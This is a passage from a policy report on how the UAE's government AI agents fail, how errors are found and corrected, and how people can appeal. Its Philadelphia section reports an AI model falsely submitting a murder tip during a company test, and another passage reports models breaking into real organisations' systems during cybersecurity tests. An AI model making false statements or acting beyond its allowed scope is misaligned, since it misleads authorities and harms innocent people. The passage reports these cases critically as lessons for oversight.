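Singapore's text has no penalties, so a company could ignore it. The UAE could more easily enforce such rules on its own ministries. If FedAI blocked any agent that lacked an owner, a permission list and a tested off switch, ministries would have to provide them before launch. Building these checks into the platform would be cheaper than adding them to hundreds of working agents in 2028.

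### When an agent, a supplier or a data centre fails

Officials may be afraid to switch off an agent if it is the only way to deliver a service. Resilience is the ability to keep serving people when an agent, a model supplier or a data centre fails. It depends on having a manual fallback, staff who know how to use it, and more than one supplier.

#### Manual fallback and trained staff

The Cabinet has approved mira as the "unified and exclusive platform" for UAE government services, according to Sky News Arabia's *"ميره" وFedAI* (2026). "Exclusive" probably means mira will replace the separate apps and websites of federal entities, though service counters and call centres may well stay open. A single platform is easier for customers, who no longer need to know which ministry issues a permit. But if ministries close their own websites, a fault in mira could cut people off from all the ministries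 at once.

Under the August 2026 design guide, a specialist takes over after a failure as well as in unusual cases. That works for one stalled application but not for a national outage. Suppose an authority receives 10,000 applications a day and has 36 officials to review difficult ones. If each application takes 20 minutes by hand, they can process about 750 a day. The authority would have to decide beforehand which applications to process first, such as those from people about to travel or lose a job.

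Keeping permits that expire during an outage valid until a week after the service returns could achieve more than extra staff. This simple rule would need a legal basis, and employers and border officers would need to know about it, so it should be in place before an outage.

Staff also forget how to do work that they no longer do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation deprives people of practice in the tasks they must take over when it fails, which tend to be the difficult ones. Nine technology companies will support the UAE's training programme for government employees, according to Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. These companies are well placed to teach employees to use agents, but employees need separate practice in working without agents. A ministry could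 switch an agent off for one quiet morning every few months and check whether its staff can still issue a licence.

#### More than one supplier

Faisal reported that FedAI has 17 partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the UAE-based Arabic.AI. Having this many suppliers should make the government less dependent on any one of them, but only if one can take over another's work.

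If an agent needs a model, a cloud service and a payment system from three companies, it stops working when any one of them fails. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the agent will be down for about 26 hours a year, compared with nine hours if it relied on only one. Two interchangeable models with the same reliability would both be down for only about half a minute a year. So 17 partners could make the system more fragile or far more robust, depending on how ministries connect them.

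A backup model is harder to arrange than a backup power supply, because it may respond differently to the same instructions and refuse people whom the first model would have approved. A ministry would have to test the backup on real cases and keep testing it as both models change.

The calculation also assumes that the two models don't fail for the same reason, but two models running in the same building might. In early March 2026, during the war in the region, Amazon Web Services reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the UAE. It advised customers in the region to back up their data and consider moving their work elsewhere. An agent that ran only in one of those buildings would have stopped, regardless of how good its model was.

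The November strategy sets a target of running at least 90% of agentic AI systems within secure government infrastructure. This would reduce the government's exposure to a commercial provider's faults and to decisions made abroad. It could also put most of the agents, and the logs that the control tower needs, in a few buildings, unless the government keeps working copies far apart. Estonia stores copies of its most important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site protections similar to an embassy's. The UAE's target, as reported, leaves open whether a site abroad could count as government infrastructure.

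## How errors are found and put right

The supervisor in the licensing example stopped the agent from suspending anyone else, but 40 engineers still had no licence. One of them was Mohammed, whose university lists him as Muhammad. To put his case right, the ministry has to do four separate things:

- Correct the record. Someone links the two spellings, so that a search for Mohammed finds his degree.
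- Reverse the decision. An officer lifts the suspension, preferably from the moment it began, so that a drawing he signed that morning still counts as a licensed engineer's work.
- Repair the effects. If a contractor sent him home from a building site, the ministry tells the contractor about the mistake and perhaps pays for the lost day.
- Fix the agent. The ministry changes it so that an empty search leads to a question for the university instead of a suspension, and tests the change before restoring the permission.

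Officials could easily make only one of these corrections and think they had finished. If they corrected only the record, his degree would appear but his licence could stay suspended, because nothing would prompt the agent to review the case again. If they only lifted the suspension, the agent might suspend him again at its next check. Fixing only the agent would protect future applicants but would not help the other 39 engineers.

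The effects of an error are the hardest part to trace. Under the April data sharing policy, another ministry might have copied the suspension before the officer lifted it, and an AI agent there could refuse the licence holder a permit that depends on his profession. The licensing ministry would have to know who had received the wrong information and send each of them a correction.

Abdullah Al Shaiba, a commentator in the UAE, also warned in a column for the Arabic daily Al Ittihad (2026) that an agent may draw on old or contradictory data and then make wrong decisions. The column is an opinion about what could happen, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

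### What the August 2026 design guide provides

The guide deals with some of this. The table follows Al Bayan's account of it.

| Kind of correction | What the guide provides |
|---|---|
| Correct the record | Customers can make corrections |
| Reverse the decision | Customers can object |
| Repair the effects | No mention |
| Fix the agent | Ministries use customers' feedback to improve the service |

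The account lists asking, correcting and objecting right after the step of giving the customer a clear result, so "correcting" could mean either changing a wrong address or getting a wrong outcome changed. The difference matters a great deal to an applicant, because a corrected address is of little use if the refusal based on the old one still stands.

Customer feedback is a weak way to find faults in an agent. Customers can report that a service was slow or confusing, but someone who received the wrong permit may still rate the service highly if it was quick and polite.

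The guide is most specific about the handover to staff, in which a specialist receives the full case. This can also help the specialist find the error. If the specialist sees that the agent searched for a degree and found nothing, checking the spelling is an obvious next step.

But something has to trigger the handover. The agent that suspended Mohammed's licence encountered no technical fault and did not treat his case as unusual. When its search returned nothing, it carried on. A customer who notices the mistake can ask for help if the assistant offers a clear way to reach a person. A ministry could also require a handover in certain situations, such as when a search fails to find a document that the applicant has used before.

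The specialist needs the authority to change the result as well as update the case file. Otherwise, the customer gets only an explanation and a referral to another office. Handovers also require staff time. If 3% of 10,000 daily requests went to specialists and each took 20 minutes, they would take 100 hours a day, which is a full day's work for about 14 people.

A ministry could spot recurring faults by recording why each case reached a specialist. One missing degree looks like a spelling mistake, but 40 missing degrees from the same university in one morning point to a fault that will keep causing errors.

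### How many errors a random check finds

Suppose an authority's agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. If staff check a random 2% of the decisions, or 200 files, they will find about two of the errors, even if they never miss a mistake in a file they read. The other 98 or so will go out unnoticed.

If the fault behind these errors goes unnoticed for 60 days, it causes 6,000 wrong decisions, and staff find about 120 of them. If they treat each one as a separate slip and correct only that decision, about 5,880 wrong decisions remain.

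Random checks are still worth doing because they measure how often the agent is wrong. After 60 days the staff have read 12,000 files, enough to put the error rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. Random checks are less useful for noticing a sudden change. If the error rate doubled overnight, the staff would find about four errors a day instead of two, but even at the normal rate they would find four or more on about one day in seven. It might take them a week to be confident that the rate had risen, and by then the agent would have made 700 extra errors.

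Faults that affect a small group are even harder to catch this way. Suppose a fault affects only applicants whose names have two common English spellings, and causes five wrong refusals a day. The 2% check would find one of them about every ten days. The authority would do better to sample these applicants separately, but it would first have to suspect that they were at risk.

Delay also adds to the repair work. The table uses assumed figures of 100 errors a day from the fault and 20 minutes for a person to correct each one.

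| Fault noticed after | Wrong decisions | Staff time to correct them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 33 hours |
| 7 days | 700 | 233 hours |
| 60 days | 6,000 | 2,000 hours |

These figures don't include the time needed to find the wrong decisions, which after 60 days are scattered among 600,000. Reading all 600,000 at three minutes each would take 30,000 hours. Once staff know the cause, they can usually use the agent's logs to narrow down the cases, for example by listing every refusal that followed a search with no results. The authority should then contact everyone on the list, including people who never complained.

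### Why complaints miss errors

Complaints cost little to collect and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor measure of how many errors an agent makes. Suppose that 40 of the day's 100 errors favour the customer, such as a permit for someone who didn't qualify. Few of those customers will complain. Of the 60 people who lose out, perhaps half assume that the decision was right or never learn that one was made, as when an agent unfairly picks a company for an audit. If half of the other 30 complain, the authority receives 15 complaints and might conclude that its error rate is 0.15%, when the true rate is 1%.

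The people who complain are also unlikely to be typical of those affected. A company with a lawyer will probably query a wrong fine, while a labourer who reads neither Arabic nor English well may pay it.

An authority that adjusted its agent only in response to complaints could make the agent less accurate. Every complaint about a wrongful refusal would be a reason to make the agent more lenient, but hardly anyone would complain about the resulting wrongful approvals.

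Errors in the customer's favour are also awkward to reverse. A family that received a permit by mistake may have relied on it to sign a lease and enrol a child in school. The authority might reasonably let such a permit run until it expires, but it couldn't do the same with a licence to store chemicals that was issued by mistake.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of people while trying to correct past overpayments. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Its system relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year.

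Suppose a student earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights would make it look as if she had earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight while claiming benefits, and the system could bill her for money she didn't owe. She might need payslips from several years earlier to disprove the debt.

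The Australian government introduced the Robodebt scheme in 2015. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, but the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, began work in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and had not complied with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. The dates after 2015 come from *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

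It took about three years from the first heavy criticism to fix the source of the errors, and longer to reverse the decisions. Well before then, tribunals had rejected income averaging in individual cases, but each ruling corrected only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method on everyone else. According to Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the commission's report described the scheme's conflict with social security law as known from the start.

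Before the commission began, an Australian Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* (2022) that the government had raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued around 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement on the commission's findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000. The two counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that it is hard to establish afterwards whom a faulty system has harmed.

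Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would shorten this kind of delay. The commission wanted the welfare agency to bring tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues to senior officials' attention. It also wanted better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It said the agency should not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allowed collection. That would limit the harm during the wait, because cancelling an unpaid debt is much easier than compensating someone who borrowed money to pay it.

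Robodebt is an imperfect guide to AI agents. Its method was simple enough to check by hand, and the commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, which better error detection would not have solved. But according to APRA, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also criticised the scheme's rushed rollout and the lengths public servants went to to please ministers who wanted savings. UAE officials are under pressure to deliver agents quickly, so they too may be reluctant to report that a popular new service is making mistakes.

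### The false tip in Philadelphia

A more recent error occurred on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, filled in a tip form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model falsely wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The police department did not know it was dealing with an AI model.

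Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after its AI model made it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Over the same 81 days, the authority with 100 errors a day would have made 8,100 wrong decisions.

The tip did little damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They did not explain why it had gone to spam, so this may have been luck. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives to question an innocent person.

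The instructions told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by modifying its training and cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is a blunt fix, but it works at once, while retraining only makes a repeat less likely. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact.

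This was a company's test that did not involve the UAE government, but agents that work across ministries could cause a similar problem. If one ministry's agent sent another a false statement in a customer's name, the second ministry would probably treat it as genuine and the customer might never see it, in which case neither would know to complain. Sending customers a copy of everything an agent submits for them would give at least one person a chance to notice the error.

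A search for past errors can miss some of them. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The search had overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and used software to pick out 9.2 million for one of its own models to review. The review found no further cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A ministry looking for everyone affected by a fault could also miss some people if it searched only the services where it expected to find errors.

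### The speed and accuracy targets

Aletihad reported that the project's strategy track is supposed to make complex decisions ten times faster and 100% more accurate, using AI-powered strategies that the government continuously analyses, tests and updates. Neither target means much without a measurement of how fast and accurate decisions were before the agents arrived, and the May announcement did not give one.

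Accuracy can't double if 90% of decisions are accurate today, so officials may have meant something else by a 100% improvement. The table lists some possible meanings, and one for the 90% improvement in the November strategy.

| Reading of the target | Accuracy if it starts at 90% |
|---|---|
| Accuracy doubles | 180%, which is impossible |
| Every error disappears | 100% |
| Half the errors disappear | 95% |
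| Nine errors in ten disappear (November strategy) | 99% |

For the authority with 10,000 decisions a day, the difference between 95% and 99% is 400 wrong decisions every day.

A ministry could measure a baseline for decisions about individuals by taking 1,000 old files at random and asking experienced officers to decide them again without seeing the original result. If 100 of the old decisions turned out to be wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 8% and 12%. The ministry should take this first sample before an agent starts, while the old way of working is still there to measure, and officers could repeat the exercise once the agent has taken over. A service that already gets 99% of decisions right would need several thousand files each time, because a fall from ten errors to five in 1,000 could easily be due to chance.

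Strategic decisions are harder to score. If a ministry predicts that a subsidy will create 5,000 jobs, someone can count the jobs two years later, but the project's deadline will have passed by then. Whether the subsidy was a better use of the money than a new hospital is a judgement that an auditor could not mark right or wrong.

The speed target also needs a starting point and an end point. Suppose a complex decision takes 100 days, of which analysis takes 20 and consulting other ministries takes 80. An agent that did the analysis instantly would cut the total to 80 days, making the process only 1.25 times as fast. To reach ten days, the government would also have to cut the consultation sharply, and other ministries may point out mistakes during that time.

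If an office used its new speed to decide ten times as many cases, its errors would rise tenfold unless it became more accurate. The authority with 100 errors a day would then make 1,000, and would need to raise its accuracy from 99% to 99.9% to get back to 100.

A fairer measure of speed would count the time until the customer has the right result. If an agent wrongly refuses a permit in five minutes and an officer grants it 60 days later, the permit has taken 60 days. The published results for the Ministry of Finance's call centre and the federal human resources assistant don't measure this. Ministries could publish three more figures for each agent: the error rate in a random sample, the average time from an error to its discovery, and the average time from discovery to full correction.

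## How a person can challenge an agent's decision

An authority will correct a mistake only if it accepts that it made one. If it thinks an agent was right to refuse an application, the applicant needs a way to require someone else to review the case.

Grace, a Kenyan cashier in Sharjah, applies to renew her residence permit. The authority refuses because its records show that she has no employer. In fact her employer merged with another company and now has a new licence number. She could respond in three ways:

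- Complain. She tells the authority that the assistant was confusing and gave her no chance to explain. The authority may apologise or improve the service, but the refusal stands.
- Ask for a correction. She asks the authority to update her employer's licence number. The record may change while the refusal stays in place, as with the engineer's missing degree.
- Appeal. She asks someone who has the power to cancel the refusal to look at her case again and decide it properly.

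An app might put all three behind a single "Help" button. If Grace's message goes to the wrong team, she may get a reply about service quality after her time to appeal has run out. An authority could avoid this by treating any message that disputes a result as an appeal.

### What an effective appeal needs

Grace first needs notice that the authority has made a decision, which she won't get if an agent just keeps asking her for documents. In that notice, the authority should also tell her whether AI made or prepared the decision, because that affects which errors she should look for. For example, an officer may have misjudged her employer's letter, but an agent may never have opened it.

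A person challenging a refusal needs reasons specific enough to answer. They can work out which document to send from "our records show no employer since 3 March", but not from "you do not meet the conditions". The notice should identify the record behind the refusal and include any explanation from the agent.

The reviewer must be able to change the result and should not be the officer who approved it. If the reviewer only reruns the application through the same agent with the same records, Grace will probably get the same answer. It would help if the reviewer read her evidence before seeing the agent's proposal, given the research on automation bias.

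Both sides should have deadlines. Grace needs enough time to get advice, and the authority has to answer while the answer is still useful to her.

Finally, her old permit should stay valid until the reviewer decides. Otherwise she could lose her job before winning the appeal. The main argument against suspending a decision automatically is that people with hopeless cases would appeal just to gain time. That is a serious problem if appeals take a year, but much less so if they take a week. An authority could also make exceptions, such as for cases involving forged documents.

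Appeals don't necessarily require many staff. If an authority refuses 1,000 applications a day and one in ten of those applicants appeals, it has 100 appeals to review. At half an hour each, the reviews take 50 hours a day, which is work for about seven officials.

### The design guide's right to object

The August 2026 design guide lets customers object to a result, but Al Bayan's account of it does not mention a reviewer, a deadline, a remedy or any suspension of the decision while someone considers the objection.

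The guide's principle of keeping customers informed should help them learn when an agent is involved in a decision. But a customer who knows she is talking to an AI assistant may not know that a second agent, inside the ministry, assessed her application.

An objection made through an assistant may also not count as a formal legal challenge. Grace might type "I object" into mira and reasonably believe that she has appealed. Under the court rules, a challenge to the authority stops the time limit from running only if she files it through the procedures in the relevant legislation. When she objects, mira could show her at once whether her objection qualifies and, if not, give her the correct form.

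### Grievances and court action

Existing UAE law gives people two main ways to challenge a government decision. They can file a grievance (a formal request for the public body to reconsider), and they can ask a court to annul the decision. People can use the two in sequence, according to *Administrative & Public Law* (Anis, 2025), a guide by a lawyer at the UAE firm Hadef & Partners. Some laws require a grievance first, and a court may decline a case if the person skipped that step.

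*Federal Decree-Law No. (42) of 2022 Promulgating the Civil Procedure Code* (UAE Legislation, 2022) sets the time limits. A person has 60 days to sue, starting when the authority publishes the decision or notifies the person, or when it is clear that the person knew all about it. Filing a grievance interrupts that period. The authority then has 60 days to answer and must give reasons if it rejects the grievance. If it doesn't answer, the law treats the grievance as rejected, and a new period for going to court begins.

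The rule on silence prevents an authority from blocking a court case by ignoring the grievance. But a silent rejection contains no reasons, so Grace could go to court knowing no more about the decision than she did at the start. She could try the government's access-to-information procedure, which Anis also describes. The government promises to respond to online requests within 15 working days, but the exemptions include trade secrets and national security. An authority might cite the trade secrets exemption to protect a supplier's model.

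Claims against the federal government go to the federal courts, starting with the Federal Court of First Instance. That court and the two above it are in Abu Dhabi. Challenges to an emirate's own decisions can go to that emirate's courts.

#### How the rules fit decisions by agents

These rules apply whether an officer or an agent prepared the decision. This helps Grace because she doesn't have to understand the agent to win. If she proves that she has an employer, she has shown that the reason for the refusal is wrong.

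The courts generally review only final decisions. Anis gives the example of a procurement committee whose choice of winning bidder still needs senior managers' endorsement. That choice is preliminary, so a losing bidder typically can't challenge it in court. By the same logic, an agent's proposal to refuse a permit would be preliminary, and the officer's approval of it would be the final decision. A person could challenge that approval, but probably not a place in a slow queue or a score that led to an audit.

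When an agent refuses an application on its own, it is less clear whether the refusal counts as an administrative decision. UAE courts define such a decision as an official expression of a public authority's intention, and no official may have known about the refusal. A court would probably attribute it to the authority that gave the agent the power to refuse, since an authority can hardly enforce a refusal while denying that it made one. Stating this in the law would save the first applicant who challenges such a refusal from having to argue the point.

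The Federal Supreme Court has recognised several grounds for annulling decisions, and Grace could use at least three of them:

- The decision rests on a defective reason, such as the outdated licence number.
- The authority broke a procedural rule. This would have to be a legal rule, so skipping a step in the design guide probably wouldn't be enough.
- Whoever made the decision lacked the power to make it. If a law reserves refusals for a particular official and an agent refused her instead, this could be a strong argument.

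A court that annuls a decision restores the situation that existed before it. An engineer who had lost a licence would get it back, but Grace's application would only be undecided again, so she might also need the court to order the authority to act. Courts can do this when the law requires the action. They can also award compensation, and can pause a decision during the case if it may cause irreparable harm.

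Only people with a direct and personal interest can sue, and ordinary UAE courts don't accept friend-of-the-court submissions from outside experts or campaign groups. A charity that noticed an agent refusing hundreds of people for the same bad reason could not bring a test case itself. It would have to find one of those people and help them sue, and a ruling for that person might not help the others, as happened for years in Australia.

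### A tax assessment, step by step

Tax disputes have their own procedure, with clearer deadlines than most. The tax auditing agent launched in May is supposed to speed up audits, according to The National, so the Federal Tax Authority may be able to assess more businesses.

In this example, the agent compares a furniture shop's value added tax return with its bank records. It finds deposits of 1.6 million dirhams that are missing from the return and mistakes these transfers between the shop's own accounts for undeclared sales. An auditor accepts the finding, and the Authority issues an assessment for 80,000 dirhams of tax, at the 5% rate, plus a penalty of 16,000 dirhams.

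The shop's rights are in the Tax Procedures Law, published in English as the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Federal Decree-Law No. 28 of 2022* (2022). The law defines a tax auditor as an employee of the Authority, so an AI agent cannot formally be the auditor. But it defines an assessment only as a decision of the Authority, and the articles on audits and assessments do not require an employee to have checked each figure. (The "tax agent" in this law is something else, a registered adviser who represents a taxpayer.)

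After the audit, the shop may see the documents and data behind the assessment. These should include the list of deposits, where the owner would probably spot the mistake in minutes. They might not include the score that led the Authority to choose the shop for an audit, because the amount of tax was not based on it.

The shop can then go through the following stages. All periods are in business days, and the time to decide includes five days for notifying the taxpayer.

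| Stage | Who decides | Time to file | Time to decide | Payment required first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the assessment (optional) | Federal Tax Authority | 40 days | 45 days | None stated |
| Reconsideration | Federal Tax Authority | 40 days | 45 days | None stated |
| Objection | Tax Disputes Resolution Committee | 40 days | 25 days | All of the tax |
| Court case | Federal court | 40 days | None stated | All of the tax and at least half of the penalties |

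These periods come from the law as amended in 2024, and the Authority and the Committee can extend them for certain reasons. Further amendments took effect on 1 January 2026 and changed, among other things, the time limits for claiming refunds, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance to implement amendments to the Tax Procedures Law* (2025). None of the changed articles listed in Mondaq's *Legal analysis of Federal Decree Law No 17 of 2025* deals with disputes.

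If the shop skips the optional review and files each request immediately, it should have the Committee's answer within 70 business days, or 14 weeks. If it waits until each filing deadline, the same two stages take up to 30 weeks.

The Authority must give reasons for its decision on reconsideration. If it doesn't answer, the shop can take the request to the Committee. A taxpayer who waits for a late answer may still be able to do this, because the Federal Supreme Court has held that even a decision made a year after the request opens a new period for going to the Committee, as reported in Mondaq's *UAE judgments and tax committee decisions on FTA reconsideration procedures*.

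The Committee is the strongest part of this procedure. It can change the result, and none of its three members has a target for adopting AI. A member of the judiciary chairs it, and the other two are tax experts. All three can recognise a transfer between two accounts even if they know little about AI agents.

The weakest part of this process is the payment rule. The shop must pay 80,000 dirhams that it does not owe before the Committee will accept its objection. It doesn't have to pay before asking for reconsideration, but the articles on reconsideration don't stop the Authority from collecting the money in the meantime. The Authority can give a taxpayer 20 business days to pay and then issue an order that a judge can enforce, possibly before it has answered the request. The rule protects public revenue from businesses that file objections just to delay payment, but a shop without spare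 cash may never reach the Committee, which is the first independent reviewer. Australia's Robodebt commission recommended that the government not collect welfare debts while they are under review or in dispute.

The shop's dispute is worth 96,000 dirhams, so the Committee's decision is final because the total is within the 100,000 limit. If the penalty were 24,000 instead of 16,000, the total would be 104,000, and either the shop or the Authority could appeal to a court. To appeal, the shop would need to have paid the tax and half the penalty, 92,000 dirhams altogether.

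A final answer within months is good for a small business. But if an agent makes the same mistake in 500 small assessments, a court might never examine the mistake. The Committee would hear only from taxpayers who could afford to object. It could tell the Authority when several objections share a cause, though the law's articles on the Committee don't require this.

### The data protection law

Article 18 of UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) gives people the right to object to decisions that result from automated processing, especially those with legal or other adverse effects. If a person asks, the organisation must "include the human element" in reviewing the decision. Article 13 lets people find out which decisions an organisation has made about them through automated processing.

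The law's definition of automated processing includes systems that work with "limited human supervision and intervention" as well as those that work alone. A bank therefore could not avoid Article 18 just by having an employee click to approve each refusal.

Article 18 would suit Grace well, but Article 2 exempts both government data and government entities from the law. Either exemption would probably defeat her objection to a federal authority's decision. Using a private supplier wouldn't change this, because the authority would still decide how to use the data.

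The exemption for government entities has at least one limit, because the law's definition of an establishment includes companies wholly owned by the federal or local government. If such a company used an agent to refuse someone a service, the person could argue that Article 18 applied because the company is not a government entity. That argument would be much weaker if the company were carrying out a ministry's decision.

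Even against a private company, people can't object if they agreed to automated processing in a contract or consented to it beforehand, or if another law requires it. The duty to provide human review is in a separate paragraph that does not repeat these exceptions, so it may still apply in these cases. The law gives organisations six months to comply after the Cabinet issues the detailed regulations, which it had not done as of June 2026.

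If the government extended Article 18 to ministries, it would need to reconsider the exception for consent. Otherwise, a person who consents with a tap to let an assistant start a renewal could also lose the right to object if the renewal is refused.

### The EU's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to public authorities, limits automated decisions. As adopted in 2016, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. In the third, the law must include suitable safeguards.

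Germany has used that last exception for taxes. Its tax offices can issue fully automated assessments, but an official has to look at the case if the taxpayer writes an explanation in a designated free-text box on the return. A similar box on the furniture shop's return could have prevented the dispute if the owner had thought to mention the transfers.

The word "solely" is the main weakness of Article 22, because an authority can argue that the article doesn't apply if an official made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 might therefore still apply when an official approves each of an agent's proposals in a few seconds.

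Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone adversely affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even when a person made the decision. High-risk uses include examining residence permit applications, so a person in Grace's position could benefit. The owner of the furniture shop probably couldn't, because the Act's preamble says systems tax authorities use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

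The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to residence permits and the later one to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so it is doubtful whether an applicant could rely on it before December 2027.

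| | UAE data law, Article 18 | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to government decisions | No | Yes | Yes, for listed uses |
| Amount of automation | Full or partial | Solely automated | A person may make the final decision |
| What the person can get | An objection and human review | Human intervention and a chance to contest, in some cases | An explanation |
| Main limit | Excludes government bodies | An official's real involvement takes a decision outside it | Does not itself provide an appeal |

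The UAE text defines an automated decision more broadly than the other two, so a Cabinet resolution applying the same wording to federal entities would in some ways go further than Article 22. None of the three suspends a decision while someone reviews it.

### The permit refusal in practice

Grace's case is a hard test of the UAE's routes for challenging a decision because she has little time, little money and no Arabic. The residence rules determine how long she may stay after a refusal. The timetable below assumes that she may stay 30 days and that the authority never replies to her grievance.

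| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The authority refuses her application |
| 5 | She files a grievance |
| 30 | Her right to stay ends |
| 65 | The authority's 60 days run out, and its silence counts as a rejection |
| 75 | She files a court case, after getting her documents translated |
| 255 to 440 | The court gives judgment |

The last row uses Anis's estimate that a straightforward case takes six to 12 months. By the time the court ruled, Grace would have spent most of a year either outside the country or in it without a permit. She could go to court sooner if the law on residence permits doesn't require a grievance first, but the judgment would still come months too late to save her job.

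Grace's best hope in court would be a temporary order letting her stay and work during the case, but the court might not agree to one. Here too, a refusal is harder to deal with than a decision that takes something away, because an engineer whose licence is suspended can go back to work once the suspension is paused, while pausing a refusal does not create a permit.

A court might not review her case at all, because courts do not normally review acts of state sovereignty, such as decisions on defence and foreign affairs. Residence permits aren't among Anis's examples of these acts or among the examples of reviewable decisions, and the authority could argue that deciding who lives in the country is an act of sovereignty.

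Language is an obstacle from the start because Arabic is the official language of the courts. Grace can speak through an interpreter at a hearing, but a legal translator approved by the Ministry of Justice has to translate any documents that aren't in Arabic, according to the UAE Government's *Civil cases*. She also has to pay a court fee when she files. If the translation and the fee cost 3,000 dirhams and she earned 2,500 a month, she would have to spend more than a month's pay before a judge read her case.

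Applying for a service will be much easier than appealing a decision. Mira is meant to let citizens, residents and visitors request services in plain language at any hour, the news site 24 reported. The first group of services, due in March 2027, includes residence services. A person could soon apply for a permit by speaking into a phone, but need to find a translator, pay a fee and bring a case in Abu Dhabi to challenge the result.

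The government could use the same technology to narrow that gap. An assistant could explain the refusal in Grace's language, help her write a grievance, translate it into Arabic and give her a dated receipt. A system that acts for the authority would have a conflict of interest if it advised her on whether to appeal, so the authority should also tell her where to find independent help.

Most of the remaining delay comes from the 60 days the authority has to answer. That is a maximum, and the Civil Procedure Code does not stop an authority from promising an answer in five working days. If the authority also kept her old permit valid until it answered, an officer could call her employer, confirm the new licence number and grant the renewal before she missed a shift.

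## Who answers when an agent causes harm

The engineer in the licensing example has his licence back, but the contractor has given his job to someone else and he has lost 30,000 dirhams. He wants the money. He also wants somebody to explain why an agent could suspend a licence just because a search came back empty. He may have to go to different people for each, because responsibility for the mistake can mean at least four things:

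- Political responsibility. The minister defends the policy of letting agents suspend licences to those who can dismiss ministers or change the policy.
- Managerial responsibility. The director general, the top official in a federal authority, answers to superiors for how the authority tested and supervised the agent.
- Legal responsibility. The ministry, an official or a supplier pays compensation or faces a penalty under the law.
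- Moral responsibility. Somebody deserves blame and owes the engineer an apology.

Legal liability and blame can arise separately. A ministry may owe compensation for harm an agent causes even if nobody in the ministry behaved badly, while a supervisor who ignored an alert without good reason deserves blame even if the person affected lost nothing and has no claim. In Bovens's terms, both also need a forum that can question the person responsible, judge the answer and impose consequences.

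### Who can question ministers and officials

The main powers come from the 1971 constitution and a few federal laws.

| Who answers | To whom | What the forum can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | The President and the Federal Supreme Council (the rulers of the seven emirates) | Hold them responsible for their ministries; the President can dismiss a minister if the prime minister proposes it |
| Ministers | Federal National Council | Ask questions, hold debates, make recommendations |
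| Directors general | Their minister or board, and the Cabinet | Assess their performance, give them instructions |
| Federal entities and their staff | UAE Accountability Authority, the state audit body | Audit accounts and performance, investigate violations, refer suspected crimes to prosecutors |
| Federal entities | Federal courts | Annul decisions, award compensation |
| All of them | The press | Publicise failures |

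Article 64 of the constitution makes each minister personally responsible for the work of the ministry. It contains no exception for work the minister did not know about, so a minister could not avoid responsibility by saying that software had made the decision. But the people who would judge the minister also support the project, which, according to Dubai Media Office, the prime minister announced under the President's directives. They might be harsh with a minister whose agents embarrassed them, but they are more likely to ask whether the minister carried out the project well than whether the project was wise.

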